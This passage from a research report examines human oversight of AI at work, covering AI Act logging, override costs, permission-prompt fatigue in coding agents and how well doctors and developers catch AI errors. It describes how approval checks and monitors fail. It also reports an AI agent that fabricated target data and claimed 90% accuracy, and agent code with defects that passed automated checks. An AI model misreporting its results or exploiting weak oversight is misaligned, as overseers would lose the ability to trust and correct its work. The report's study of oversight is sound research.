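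The Act does not list what a log must contain for most systems. For remote biometric identification, the log must record the period of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not expressly require a record of who accepted a performance score or a medical risk score, or why. Six months of logs may also be too little, since an employee who challenges an annual appraisal may need data from 11 months earlier.

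Employers who record more than the law requires face a conflict, because records of decisions also show how the people who made them work. The entry about Dr Rossi shows that she overrode the score six minutes after it appeared. After a year of such entries, the hospital would know how often each doctor disagrees with the AI and how long each one takes. It could use this to find doctors who approve every score within seconds. It could also put pressure on those who override most often, and doctors who expected this might accept wrong scores.

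European law restricts some of this monitoring, as Amazon's fine in France and the powers of German works councils show. Under the AI Act, a system that evaluates developers using logs of their code reviews could itself count as high-risk.

A hospital can reduce the conflict by storing a code in place of the doctor's name and letting a small team look up the name only after a complaint or an incident. It could still compare overrides by shift or type of patient. In a department with three doctors, however, a code gives little protection, because anyone with the rota can work out who was on duty. The hospital also can't remove the link to the name altogether, because it couldn't then establish who answers for a decision.

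## What each group wants to control

Control over an AI system involves several powers, and people often have one without the others. Dr Rossi could move a patient up the queue, but she probably could not have refused to use the risk score, changed what it measures or switched it off.

| Power | Who usually holds it | What it costs to use |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to use the AI | Employers; developers often also choose task by task | Slower work, and possible blame for ignoring a useful tool |
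| Setting its limits | Developers, for their own agents; suppliers and central teams, for managers' and experts' tools | Time, and useful work that the limits block |
| Approving steps | Developers, for an agent's plans and actions | Attention, and delay while the agent waits |
| Overriding a result | People managers and subject-matter experts, case by case | Time, an explanation, and blame if the override turns out badly |
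| Stopping or changing the system | Developers, for a single run; senior managers and technical teams, for a shared system | Disruption for everyone who relies on it |

The middle column is partly inference, and workplaces differ.

The groups also seem to want different kinds of control. Most developers in Stack Overflow's survey insisted on approving system changes before an agent made them. Doctors may be content for AI to sort cases as long as doctors decide what happens next. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, a GP who expected to be held liable was willing to let a system flag cases red, amber or green but said, "I don't want you to make the decision."

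There is less evidence on what managers of staff want. They can usually override a score, but that is a poor remedy when the score is badly designed. If a system marks a junior lawyer down for slow replies during trials, the manager might have to correct the score every month, when one change to the system would fix the problem.

### Oversight as a feedback loop

*Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) explains oversight in companies using control theory, the engineering study of feedback loops. A thermostat, for example, measures a room at 17 degrees, compares that with its target of 20, and turns on the heating. If an AI system sets a hotel's room prices and adjusts them as bookings come in, the software and the staff who set prices with it also form a loop. The overseer stands outside the loop, judges whether the whole arrangement works, and can change its goals,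 take decisions away from it or shut it down.

On this definition, someone who approves every price is part of the loop and not an overseer. That is narrower than the AI Act's idea of oversight, which includes overriding a single output. But it draws attention to the need for a second person, because someone who approves 300 prices a day will get tired, and someone else has to notice when the approvals become careless. Salgado-Criado therefore describes oversight in layers. For example, a commercial director might oversee the pricing team and its software, while the board oversees the director.

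Suppose a hotel with 100 rooms aims to earn at least €90 a night per available room and keep its guest rating at 8 out of 10 or higher. At €120 a night it sells 75 rooms, which brings in €90 per available room. The AI then raises the price to €150. The hotel sells 64 rooms and earns €96 per available room, but guests feel overcharged and the rating slips to 7.6. A manager who compares both results with their targets can correct the problem by capping the price at €135.

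If the dashboard leaves out guest ratings, the manager sees only that revenue is above target and has no reason to step in. Months later, poor reviews have put off new guests, so the hotel sells 54 rooms a night and revenue is down to €81. Even then, the manager may blame the weather or a competitor.

Delay can stop the feedback loop from working even when the manager measures the right things. Suppose she cuts the price by €10, but most guests book four weeks ahead. If she checks occupancy every week and cuts the price again whenever occupancy hasn't recovered, she will have made four cuts before she sees the effect of the first. The hotel may then fill at far lower prices than necessary. New bookings would be a better measure because they respond within days.

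Some measurements are missing because nobody can make them. Salgado-Criado gives the example of wrongly rejected job candidates, because the employer never finds out how they would have performed. Rereading a sample of rejected applications shows only how promising the candidates look on paper.

Salgado-Criado also interviewed ten managers in Spain between March and May 2023, mostly about AI in airlines, hotels, banks and shops, and drew five design criteria from their answers.

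| Criterion | How it affects oversight |
|---|---|
| Significance of the decisions | One person may examine a decision to close a shop, while a group reviews thousands of small pricing decisions in aggregate. Irreversible decisions need more human involvement. |
| Goals | Overseers need to be able to change priorities. One retailer's system maximised profit margins even when shops needed to clear excess stock, so staff had to change the model directly. |
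| Complexity of the system | People can adjust a slow system from a dashboard, but a fast one needs automatic alarms and containment. |
| Skills | Overseers need to know the business and the model's limitations, exercise independent judgement and cope with stress. |
| Culture and accountability | Every system had a human overseer, mainly because the company wanted someone to answer for it. |

The criteria can conflict. Interviewees said that companies often judge analysts on business results that the analysts only partly control. A hotel manager whose bonus depends on revenue has little incentive to add guest ratings to the dashboard, even if she understands the model well.

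Only the interviewees from banks said they were responsible for systems that the AI Act would class as high-risk. The interviews predate today's AI agents, and Salgado-Criado did not test whether the criteria improve oversight. The criteria are most useful as a checklist for finding a missing target, a slow measurement or a manager who has no way to make corrections.

### What product managers delegate

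Product managers direct a product, and only some of them also manage people. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft between April and June 2025 and interviewed 15. Of the 731 respondents whose job details the researchers could check, 17 percent also managed people.

Among respondents who did not manage people, 73 percent used generative AI to draft or refine documents, 52 percent to summarise them and 12 percent to write code or build prototypes. Product managers readily delegated formatting and meeting notes. They were more reluctant to delegate work they saw as central to their profession or felt highly accountable for, such as product specifications.

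Respondents differed on whether to give the same task to AI. One had handed a newsletter over to it, while a former journalist refused to "dilute" their voice with it. One person felt discouraged from using AI because their teammates opposed it.

The newsletter's author considered the AI responsible for producing the newsletter but remained accountable for it, because it appeared under the author's name and any mistakes would reflect badly on them. Another participant said that a person who makes a terrible mistake may go to jail, while an AI "doesn't care". A third said that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors".

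These are good reasons for a person to answer for the result, but they don't ensure that anyone checks it. In the survey, 67 percent of those who did not manage people were aware of problems such as bias and misinformation in AI output, but only 49 percent regularly did anything to reduce them. One respondent spent a lot of time improving work from colleagues who had clearly used AI and not revised the results, even though those colleagues were still nominally accountable for it.

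Product managers could also be accountable for AI-assisted work that they were not free to avoid. One wrote that staff had "no choice but to use GenAI at work", and a quarter of the people managers reported pressure from leadership to increase its use. These managers mostly used AI to help evaluate employees, for example by summarising feedback from colleagues. Like other people managers, they may have to defend an appraisal that AI helped to write.

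Microsoft sells generative AI and strongly encourages its staff to use it, so the pressure may be weaker elsewhere. Only 17 percent of the 5,111 people who received the survey completed it, and they may have had stronger views than those who did not.

### When accepting is easier than overriding

A person can have full authority to override an AI and still have good reason not to. Suppose a doctor sees 40 risk scores in a shift and disagrees with ten. Accepting a score takes one click, but overriding one requires a written explanation that takes three minutes. Overriding all ten would take half an hour, while patients wait and the department misses its waiting-time target. If she overrides only the three she thinks are most wrong, the log will contain 37 acceptances, although she agreed with only 30 scores.

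*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this kind of restraint mathematically. Its example is a caseworker who places homeless households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is better but scarcer. A rule recommends who should get transitional housing, and the caseworker can override it only a limited number of times. The best strategy is to override when the immediate gain exceeds the value of saving the override for later.

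For example, say a caseworker has one override and two decisions left. Half the time the recommendation is already the best choice, and otherwise an override gains an average of ten months of stable housing. Saving the override for the last decision is therefore worth five months on average, so the caseworker should use it now only if it would gain at least five months. If it would gain four months, the caseworker should accept a recommendation they know is not the best.

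If every possible gain doubled, this threshold would double too, and the caseworker would override just as often. The best strategy depends on how the gains vary. The caseworker does better to save overrides for rare cases if most gains are modest but a few are enormous, and to use them early and routinely if the gains are all similar.

Records from homelessness services in St Louis partly fit the model. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places became free, and overrode most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing. The researchers reconstructed the default rule from past decisions, so the data do not show how caseworkers respond to a deployed AI.

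Silent disagreement does more damage if the system learns from what people do. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using clinicians' overrides as feedback to improve recommendations, which could supply the correction in Salgado-Criado's loop. But in the example of the 40 scores, a system that treated every acceptance as agreement would be trained to repeat seven scores that the doctor thought were wrong.

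Fear of blame can also discourage overrides. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) describes a "double bind" in US malpractice law, under which physicians bear responsibility whether they follow harmful AI advice or ignore helpful advice. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues, however, that following the machine looks legally safer. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues' *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) cites US experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. Court-appointed experts decide the question in some other legal systems and may see it differently. In the interviews that included the GP, only three of 20 clinicians said unprompted that they worried about the legal consequences of not following a recommendation.

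*Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) proposes that hospitals formally protect clinicians who override a flawed recommendation. This would help, but clinicians often can't know in advance whether a recommendation is flawed. To encourage honest overrides, the protection would also have to cover reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong.

Another remedy is to make accepting a recommendation take effort too. *Augmentation or erosion?* says clinicians should record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system produced it. But if each of the 40 scores needed a three-minute note, the doctor would spend two hours of the shift writing. A hospital could instead ask for one-line reasons, or for explanations of a random sample of acceptances.

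*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people tended to override incorrect risk scores, even when doing so required a supervisor's approval.

### How often people override AI at work

Published override rates are rare. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, and only four reported how often clinicians overrode alerts. In those four, the rates ranged from 12 to 38 percent.

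Rejection rates can change a great deal after a system arrives. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* followed 389 radiologists at a US health system. In the first year, they rejected 30 percent of the blood clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12 percent. They may have learned when the AI was right or simply started to defer to it. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2 to 3 percent of cases throughout.

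By contrast, doctors at a Taiwanese hospital accepted fewer of an alert system's suggestions during 2023. The system warned them when a drug did not match any diagnosis on the patient's record, and suggested diagnoses that would fit. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, found that the share of flagged prescriptions for which doctors accepted a suggestion fell from 72 to 51 percent. Eye doctors accepted 97 percent and rheumatologists none, so the hospital's average is a poor guide to how well the system suited any one specialty.

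Judges also depart from AI advice fairly often. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

The same override rate can result from very different behaviour. One group of radiologists moved the cursor over 8 percent of the AI's alerts to see more detail, and another did so for 45 percent, but both agreed with 81 percent of the clots the AI reported. The first group may have been ignoring the AI while the second was checking it closely. A third group, which moved the cursor over 26 percent of alerts, agreed most often, at 91 percent.

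None of these studies covers people managers, though employers could calculate a rate from their own records.

### More approval steps or better placed ones

Approving each step lets a person stop a harmful action before it happens, which matters most when nobody can undo it. But people stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most of the actions were probably safe, so a high rate is not necessarily a bad sign. But 62 percent of users had at some point turned off the requests or told the agent not to ask again about commands, which suggests that many found the requests a nuisance.

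Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it, and the share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and the company published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, the decline is a reason to doubt that more prompts would add much protection.

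When Claude Code asked users for approval, they rejected 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual actions. This shows that people use plan approval to exercise control. It does not show that they catch more errors in plans, because many rejections probably concerned preferences rather than dangers. A plan also takes less work to change, because the agent has not yet carried it out.

The Taiwanese alerts offer some support for asking doctors less often. Doctors received one for only 2.3 percent of prescriptions and accepted a suggestion in 57 percent of those cases. By contrast, a review that Liu and colleagues cite found that doctors overrode 46 to 96 percent of medication alerts. But the study had no comparison group, and some of its authors worked for the system's developer. Doctors could also accept a suggestion just by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which they might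 do to clear the alert.

Another option is to let the AI work and interrupt it when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. The figures fit that view, but they don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Dhanorkar's participants rarely watched their agents at work, so they would have missed many chances to intervene.

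Organisations can require approval for actions that a later interruption could not undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person who approved only irreversible actions would see about eight requests per thousand actions and could read each one properly. However, Anthropic used its own AI model to classify the actions, and if an organisation relied on such a model, any irreversible action it labelled harmless would go ahead without approval. People would therefore still need to check a sample of the actions that nobody approved.

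For agents that take many small steps, the evidence favours having a person approve the plan, any irreversible action and the finished result before it takes effect, rather than every step. It does not justify removing people from serious individual decisions, such as refusing a loan or dismissing an employee. The law firm's partner doesn't need to approve every monthly update to a junior lawyer's score, but should examine the score before it affects a bonus or a dismissal. The partner needs enough time to ask the lawyer about it and the authority to change the outcome.

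## Whether overseers catch the AI's errors

The law firm's partner can have the time and authority to correct a junior lawyer's score and still approve a wrong one because nothing about it looks wrong. Researchers who test how well people catch errors have to count both the wrong output that overseers accept and the correct output that they reject.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying oversight with signal detection theory, which measures how well someone can tell a signal from noise. For an overseer, the signal is an AI error. Objecting to a wrong recommendation is a hit, accepting it is a miss, and objecting to a correct one is a false alarm.

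Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer objects to 60 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the correct ones.

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong recommendations | 30 hits | 20 misses |
| 950 correct recommendations | 95 false alarms | 855 correct acceptances |

The reviewer catches more than half of the errors, but only 30 of the 125 objections (24 percent) are right. Correct recommendations are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so objecting to even a small share of the correct ones produces many false alarms.

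Two numbers describe this reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well they distinguish wrong recommendations from correct ones. The criterion, c, is how much evidence of an error they need before they object. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. For this reviewer, z(H) is 0.25 and z(F) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5 and c is about 0.5. Someone who objects to wrong and correct recommendations equally often has a d′ of 0. A positive c means a person is reluctant to object, and a negative c means they object readily.

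A reviewer can catch more errors without getting better at recognising them. If this reviewer became more suspicious and objected to 80 percent of the wrong recommendations, with the same d′, they would also object to about 24 percent of the correct ones. They would catch 40 errors instead of 30, but raise about 230 false alarms instead of 95. Catching 40 errors with only 95 false alarms would require a d′ of about 2.1, which might take better information or more time for each case.

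How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on the costs. If the recommendations are yes-or-no decisions and the reviewer reverses every one they object to, 115 decisions end up wrong, compared with 50 if nobody had checked. That is still worthwhile if missing an error does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm, as it might when the choice is between missing a cancer and ordering an extra scan. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for the best threshold:

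β* = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [(value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

Here β* is how many times likelier the evidence must be if the recommendation is wrong than if it is correct before the reviewer should object. The first fraction is 19 in this example, so β* is also 19 if both kinds of mistake matter equally. If missing an error matters 19 times as much as objecting to a correct recommendation, β* is 1, and the reviewer should object whenever the evidence favours an error at all.

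Tests of overseers usually contain few errors, and the formula for d′ gives an infinite value when someone catches them all. To avoid this, researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90 percent.

### Silent defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on errors that appear without any on-screen warning. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python programming tasks. The agent produced correct code in two tasks and a silent defect, which the automated checks did not detect, in two others. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

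Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the overall rate reflects these particular defects more than developers in general. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but what they did often could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

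| Step | Silent-defect cases that reached it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two defects in other ways. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether signs of a problem are available to overseers and whether overseers notice them. In about half the cases here, participants never produced the evidence, and in five they had it in front of them but misread it. Treating passing tests as proof, as many of Dhanorkar's developers did, has this weakness.

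Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference may be time spent repairing the code. A visible failure may have briefly made them more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

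Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in short tasks. Developers at work know their own projects better, but they also have to find defects in far more code. The detection rate isn't enough to calculate d′, which would also require knowing how often participants changed code that was already correct.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether professionals would resist advice from a discriminatory AI. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for a job. To simulate a loan, they also received a sum of money that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back.

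The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" AI didn't use those two characteristics. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group had no AI, one had the fair AI and one had the generic AI. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

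Participants followed the two AIs equally often, and neither very closely. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants differed by two points, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In signal detection terms, people who reject both kinds of advice equally often have zero sensitivity to the difference between them. Lack of information doesn't explain this result, because the researchers had told participants which AI they were using and had warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

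Even this weak influence changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues say their participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject software's advice even when it would help, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI, so the experiment also paid people to go along with discrimination, as an employer might do unintentionally.

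Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants suggest that similar pressures exist at work. They saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager with similarly conflicting duties. Such a manager may recognise a discriminatory recommendation and still accept it. The participants also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

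Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that measuring how well people detect unfairness requires a standard of fairness. For example, the Commission's fair AI still used income. Someone who thinks using income disadvantages women would count some of its recommendations as errors, which would change an overseer's score.

The experiment was run in the summer of 2023 and used random forests, a fairly simple kind of model that combines many decision trees. People may respond differently to a current system that can generate a fluent written argument for its choice. The participants also chose among strangers, so the results are only indirect evidence about managers who check scores for their own staff.

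### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70 percent of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

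Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given some wrong advice scored 73.3 percent. The first group put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1 percent. The second group got wrong advice in only half of its cases, so if it did as well as the first group in the other half, the 14.4-point difference would be about 29 points in the cases with wrong advice.

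The trial had no group without AI, so the gap may combine two effects. Automation bias may have led some doctors to follow wrong advice when they would otherwise have been right. Others may have been wrong even without AI, and lacked the correct advice that helped the comparison group.

A trial in lung pathology makes it possible to roughly separate errors caused by AI from errors pathologists would have made anyway, because they made diagnoses both with and without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports about 120 AI-assisted diagnoses in which the AI's answer was wrong. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of them, or 77.5 percent. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the 77.5 percent figure taken alone would exaggerate automation bias. In the other 12, the pathologist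 had been correct without AI.

Pathologists lost 12 correct answers across the 120 diagnoses. At most 39 of the 120 can have been right without AI, so pathologists lost at least three in ten of the answers they would have got right. However, the AI was wrong in only 2.3 percent of assisted diagnoses, and far more diagnoses improved with it than worsened. With AI, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to correct, while 32 lost accuracy.

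Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found automation bias in about 7 percent of cases. It did not find that the bias was more frequent under time pressure, possibly because there were too few cases to tell, but time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors more severe.

Few studies report both how often doctors reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) report both in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 doctors in a simulated intensive care ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of two treatments, then saw an AI's recommended doses and said whether they would stop the AI from giving those doses automatically.

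The doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about −0.2. They were therefore about as good at telling wrong from right as the invented reviewer, but much more likely to object. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, they would stop about 42 of those and 276 safe ones. They might do worse in practice, because the unsafe doses in the experiment were extreme and so easier to spot.

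Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones. When a recommendation was unsafe, however, they did not look more at the patient's monitor or chart, or at the AI's explanations. They seem to have recognised strange doses from what they already knew, which would not help them catch a dose that looked normal but was wrong for the particular patient.

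All of these studies tested wrong advice, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that earlier forms of automation also led people to overlook problems that the system failed to flag. For example, an emergency doctor may never check the low score of a patient whom the AI has placed at the bottom of the queue.

### Whether expertise protects

Expertise usually helps people catch errors, but experts still miss some. In Dissanayake's experiment, programmers who rated themselves as beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference, so using these tools often may not teach people to check them.

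*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment with 27 radiologists that found a similar pattern. The radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
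|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have missed the benefit of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell by 37 points even in the most experienced group. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found a strong protective effect of more advanced training in breast imaging, but it tested only 20 trainees and used written descriptions instead of images.

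In the intensive care simulation, by contrast, senior doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and juniors 79 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps anyone who works in intensive care can recognise an extreme dose. Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases and seniors in 28 percent, and these second opinions would probably have prevented some of the juniors' mistakes.

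Expertise may make people better at telling cases apart without preventing AI advice from changing how much evidence they require. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI's recommendations were right 70 percent of the time. People who saw them were no more or less accurate overall than people without AI, but they needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. This shift was largest when an explanation accompanied the recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present (sensitivity), but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they needed to say so (the criterion). Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices. That goes a little far, since all of the participants were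 laypeople.

Experts also need time to use what they know. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent would invent that information from the same variables it then used for prediction, so the accuracy it reported, 90 percent or more, was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this flaw. Experts questioned the agent's assumptions more often but finished less of the task. Participants who trusted the agent more were more confident and satisfied, but raters did not judge their work to be better.

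### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal is for overseers to decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. They then have something to compare it with, and they keep practising, which may limit any loss of skill. The intensive care doctors did this and stopped most unsafe doses, but no group saw the AI's dose first, so deciding first may not be the reason they did well.

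*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets in which people judged, for example, whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. When the AI contradicted them, people kept their own answer 80 percent of the time if the AI was wrong and 66 percent of the time if it was right. They therefore distinguished wrong advice from correct advice only weakly (d′ of about 0.4). They avoided bad advice mostly by sticking to their first answer, and much less by recognising that the advice was bad.

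In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared seeing the AI's analysis first with answering first in a randomised trial of 70 US doctors. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, which was not a significant difference. However, the AI-first group scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Because the AI was usually right and the researchers inserted no errors, the trial could show whether doctors lose accuracy by answering first, but it could hardly show whether answering first helps them catch the AI's errors.

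In the trial, doctors who answered before consulting the AI then pasted their answers into it along with the case. The researchers had instructed the system to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but judging from the transcripts, the answers seemed to influence its analysis anyway. A doctor could then mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation. Sending the AI only the case would avoid this.

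Having overseers decide before they see the AI's answer makes most sense where the AI's errors are serious and the overseer is good at the task unaided. If the AI is much more accurate than the overseer, a habit of defending their own first answer will do more harm than good.

### Tiebreakers, warnings and feedback

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI judge each case separately and that, if they disagree, a second person decide without seeing the AI's answer. Suppose that people and the AI are each right 80 percent of the time and that their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, both will be right in 640 and exactly one in 320. The second person gets 256 of those 320 right, for a total of 896 correct decisions. If the first person instead received the AI's advice and responded to it as people did in the ten datasets, the total would be about 822.

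Real errors overlap, so the actual gain was smaller. Across the datasets, the tiebreaker method was right 4.5 percentage points more often than people with AI advice. The researchers calculated this by combining decisions people had already made, and did not try the method in a workplace. Depending on the dataset, between 22 and 49 percent of cases needed a second person.

However, the method was worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the method's decisions were right about 12 percentage points less often than those of people who received AI advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. An organisation that wants the most correct decisions might reasonably adopt it, but one that appoints overseers mainly to stop rare and serious AI errors should be more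 hesitant.

Warnings can help if they concern the particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They can't have achieved this just by rejecting all the advice, because half of it was correct. The trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped. The rating models may also be better at spotting errors that researchers planted than errors the models would make themselves.

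General warnings are less promising. The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, fear that providers will do this with a simple notice. They argue that the law should require measures that actually reduce the bias, and that employers control many of its causes, such as workload. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice was wrong. A notice might even backfire, since overseers who become more suspicious of every recommendation will also reject more correct ones, without getting better at telling which are wrong.

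Feedback could improve sensitivity by showing people which errors they miss. The Commission's participants complained that they had no way of knowing whether their decisions were right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Dissanayake's participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in their first three tasks, and 18 of 35 after seeing their results. They did not check more often, but more of their checks could reveal the defect, and they recognised it more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the study had no comparison group without feedback.

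Participants who missed a silent defect in the second round were almost as confident as those who fixed one, with average ratings of 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5. An employer who asked overseers to flag the approvals they felt unsure about would therefore not hear about most of the missed errors.

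## How organisations can divide and support oversight work

An organisation has to decide beforehand who checks what, who may change the system and how much time each person gets, because overseers' own confidence isn't a reliable sign of when a second look is needed.

### Who could change a customer-support chatbot

A software company had to decide who would do what when it built a customer support chatbot. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the project from the diaries of two engineers who worked on it, and adds interviews with eight AI experts. Management set the priorities, support staff knew how to solve customers' problems, and software engineers knew what the company's systems could handle. An AI engineer turned their input into specifications and went back to them as plans changed.

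The first prototype searched the product manuals and had a language model write answers from what it found. Its answers often differed from what support staff did in practice. For example, a manual might tell customers to reinstall a program when staff know that restarting it usually fixes the fault. The company then redesigned the chatbot around human-written procedures, with fixed rules for choosing between them. A language model still helped classify questions and pick out details.

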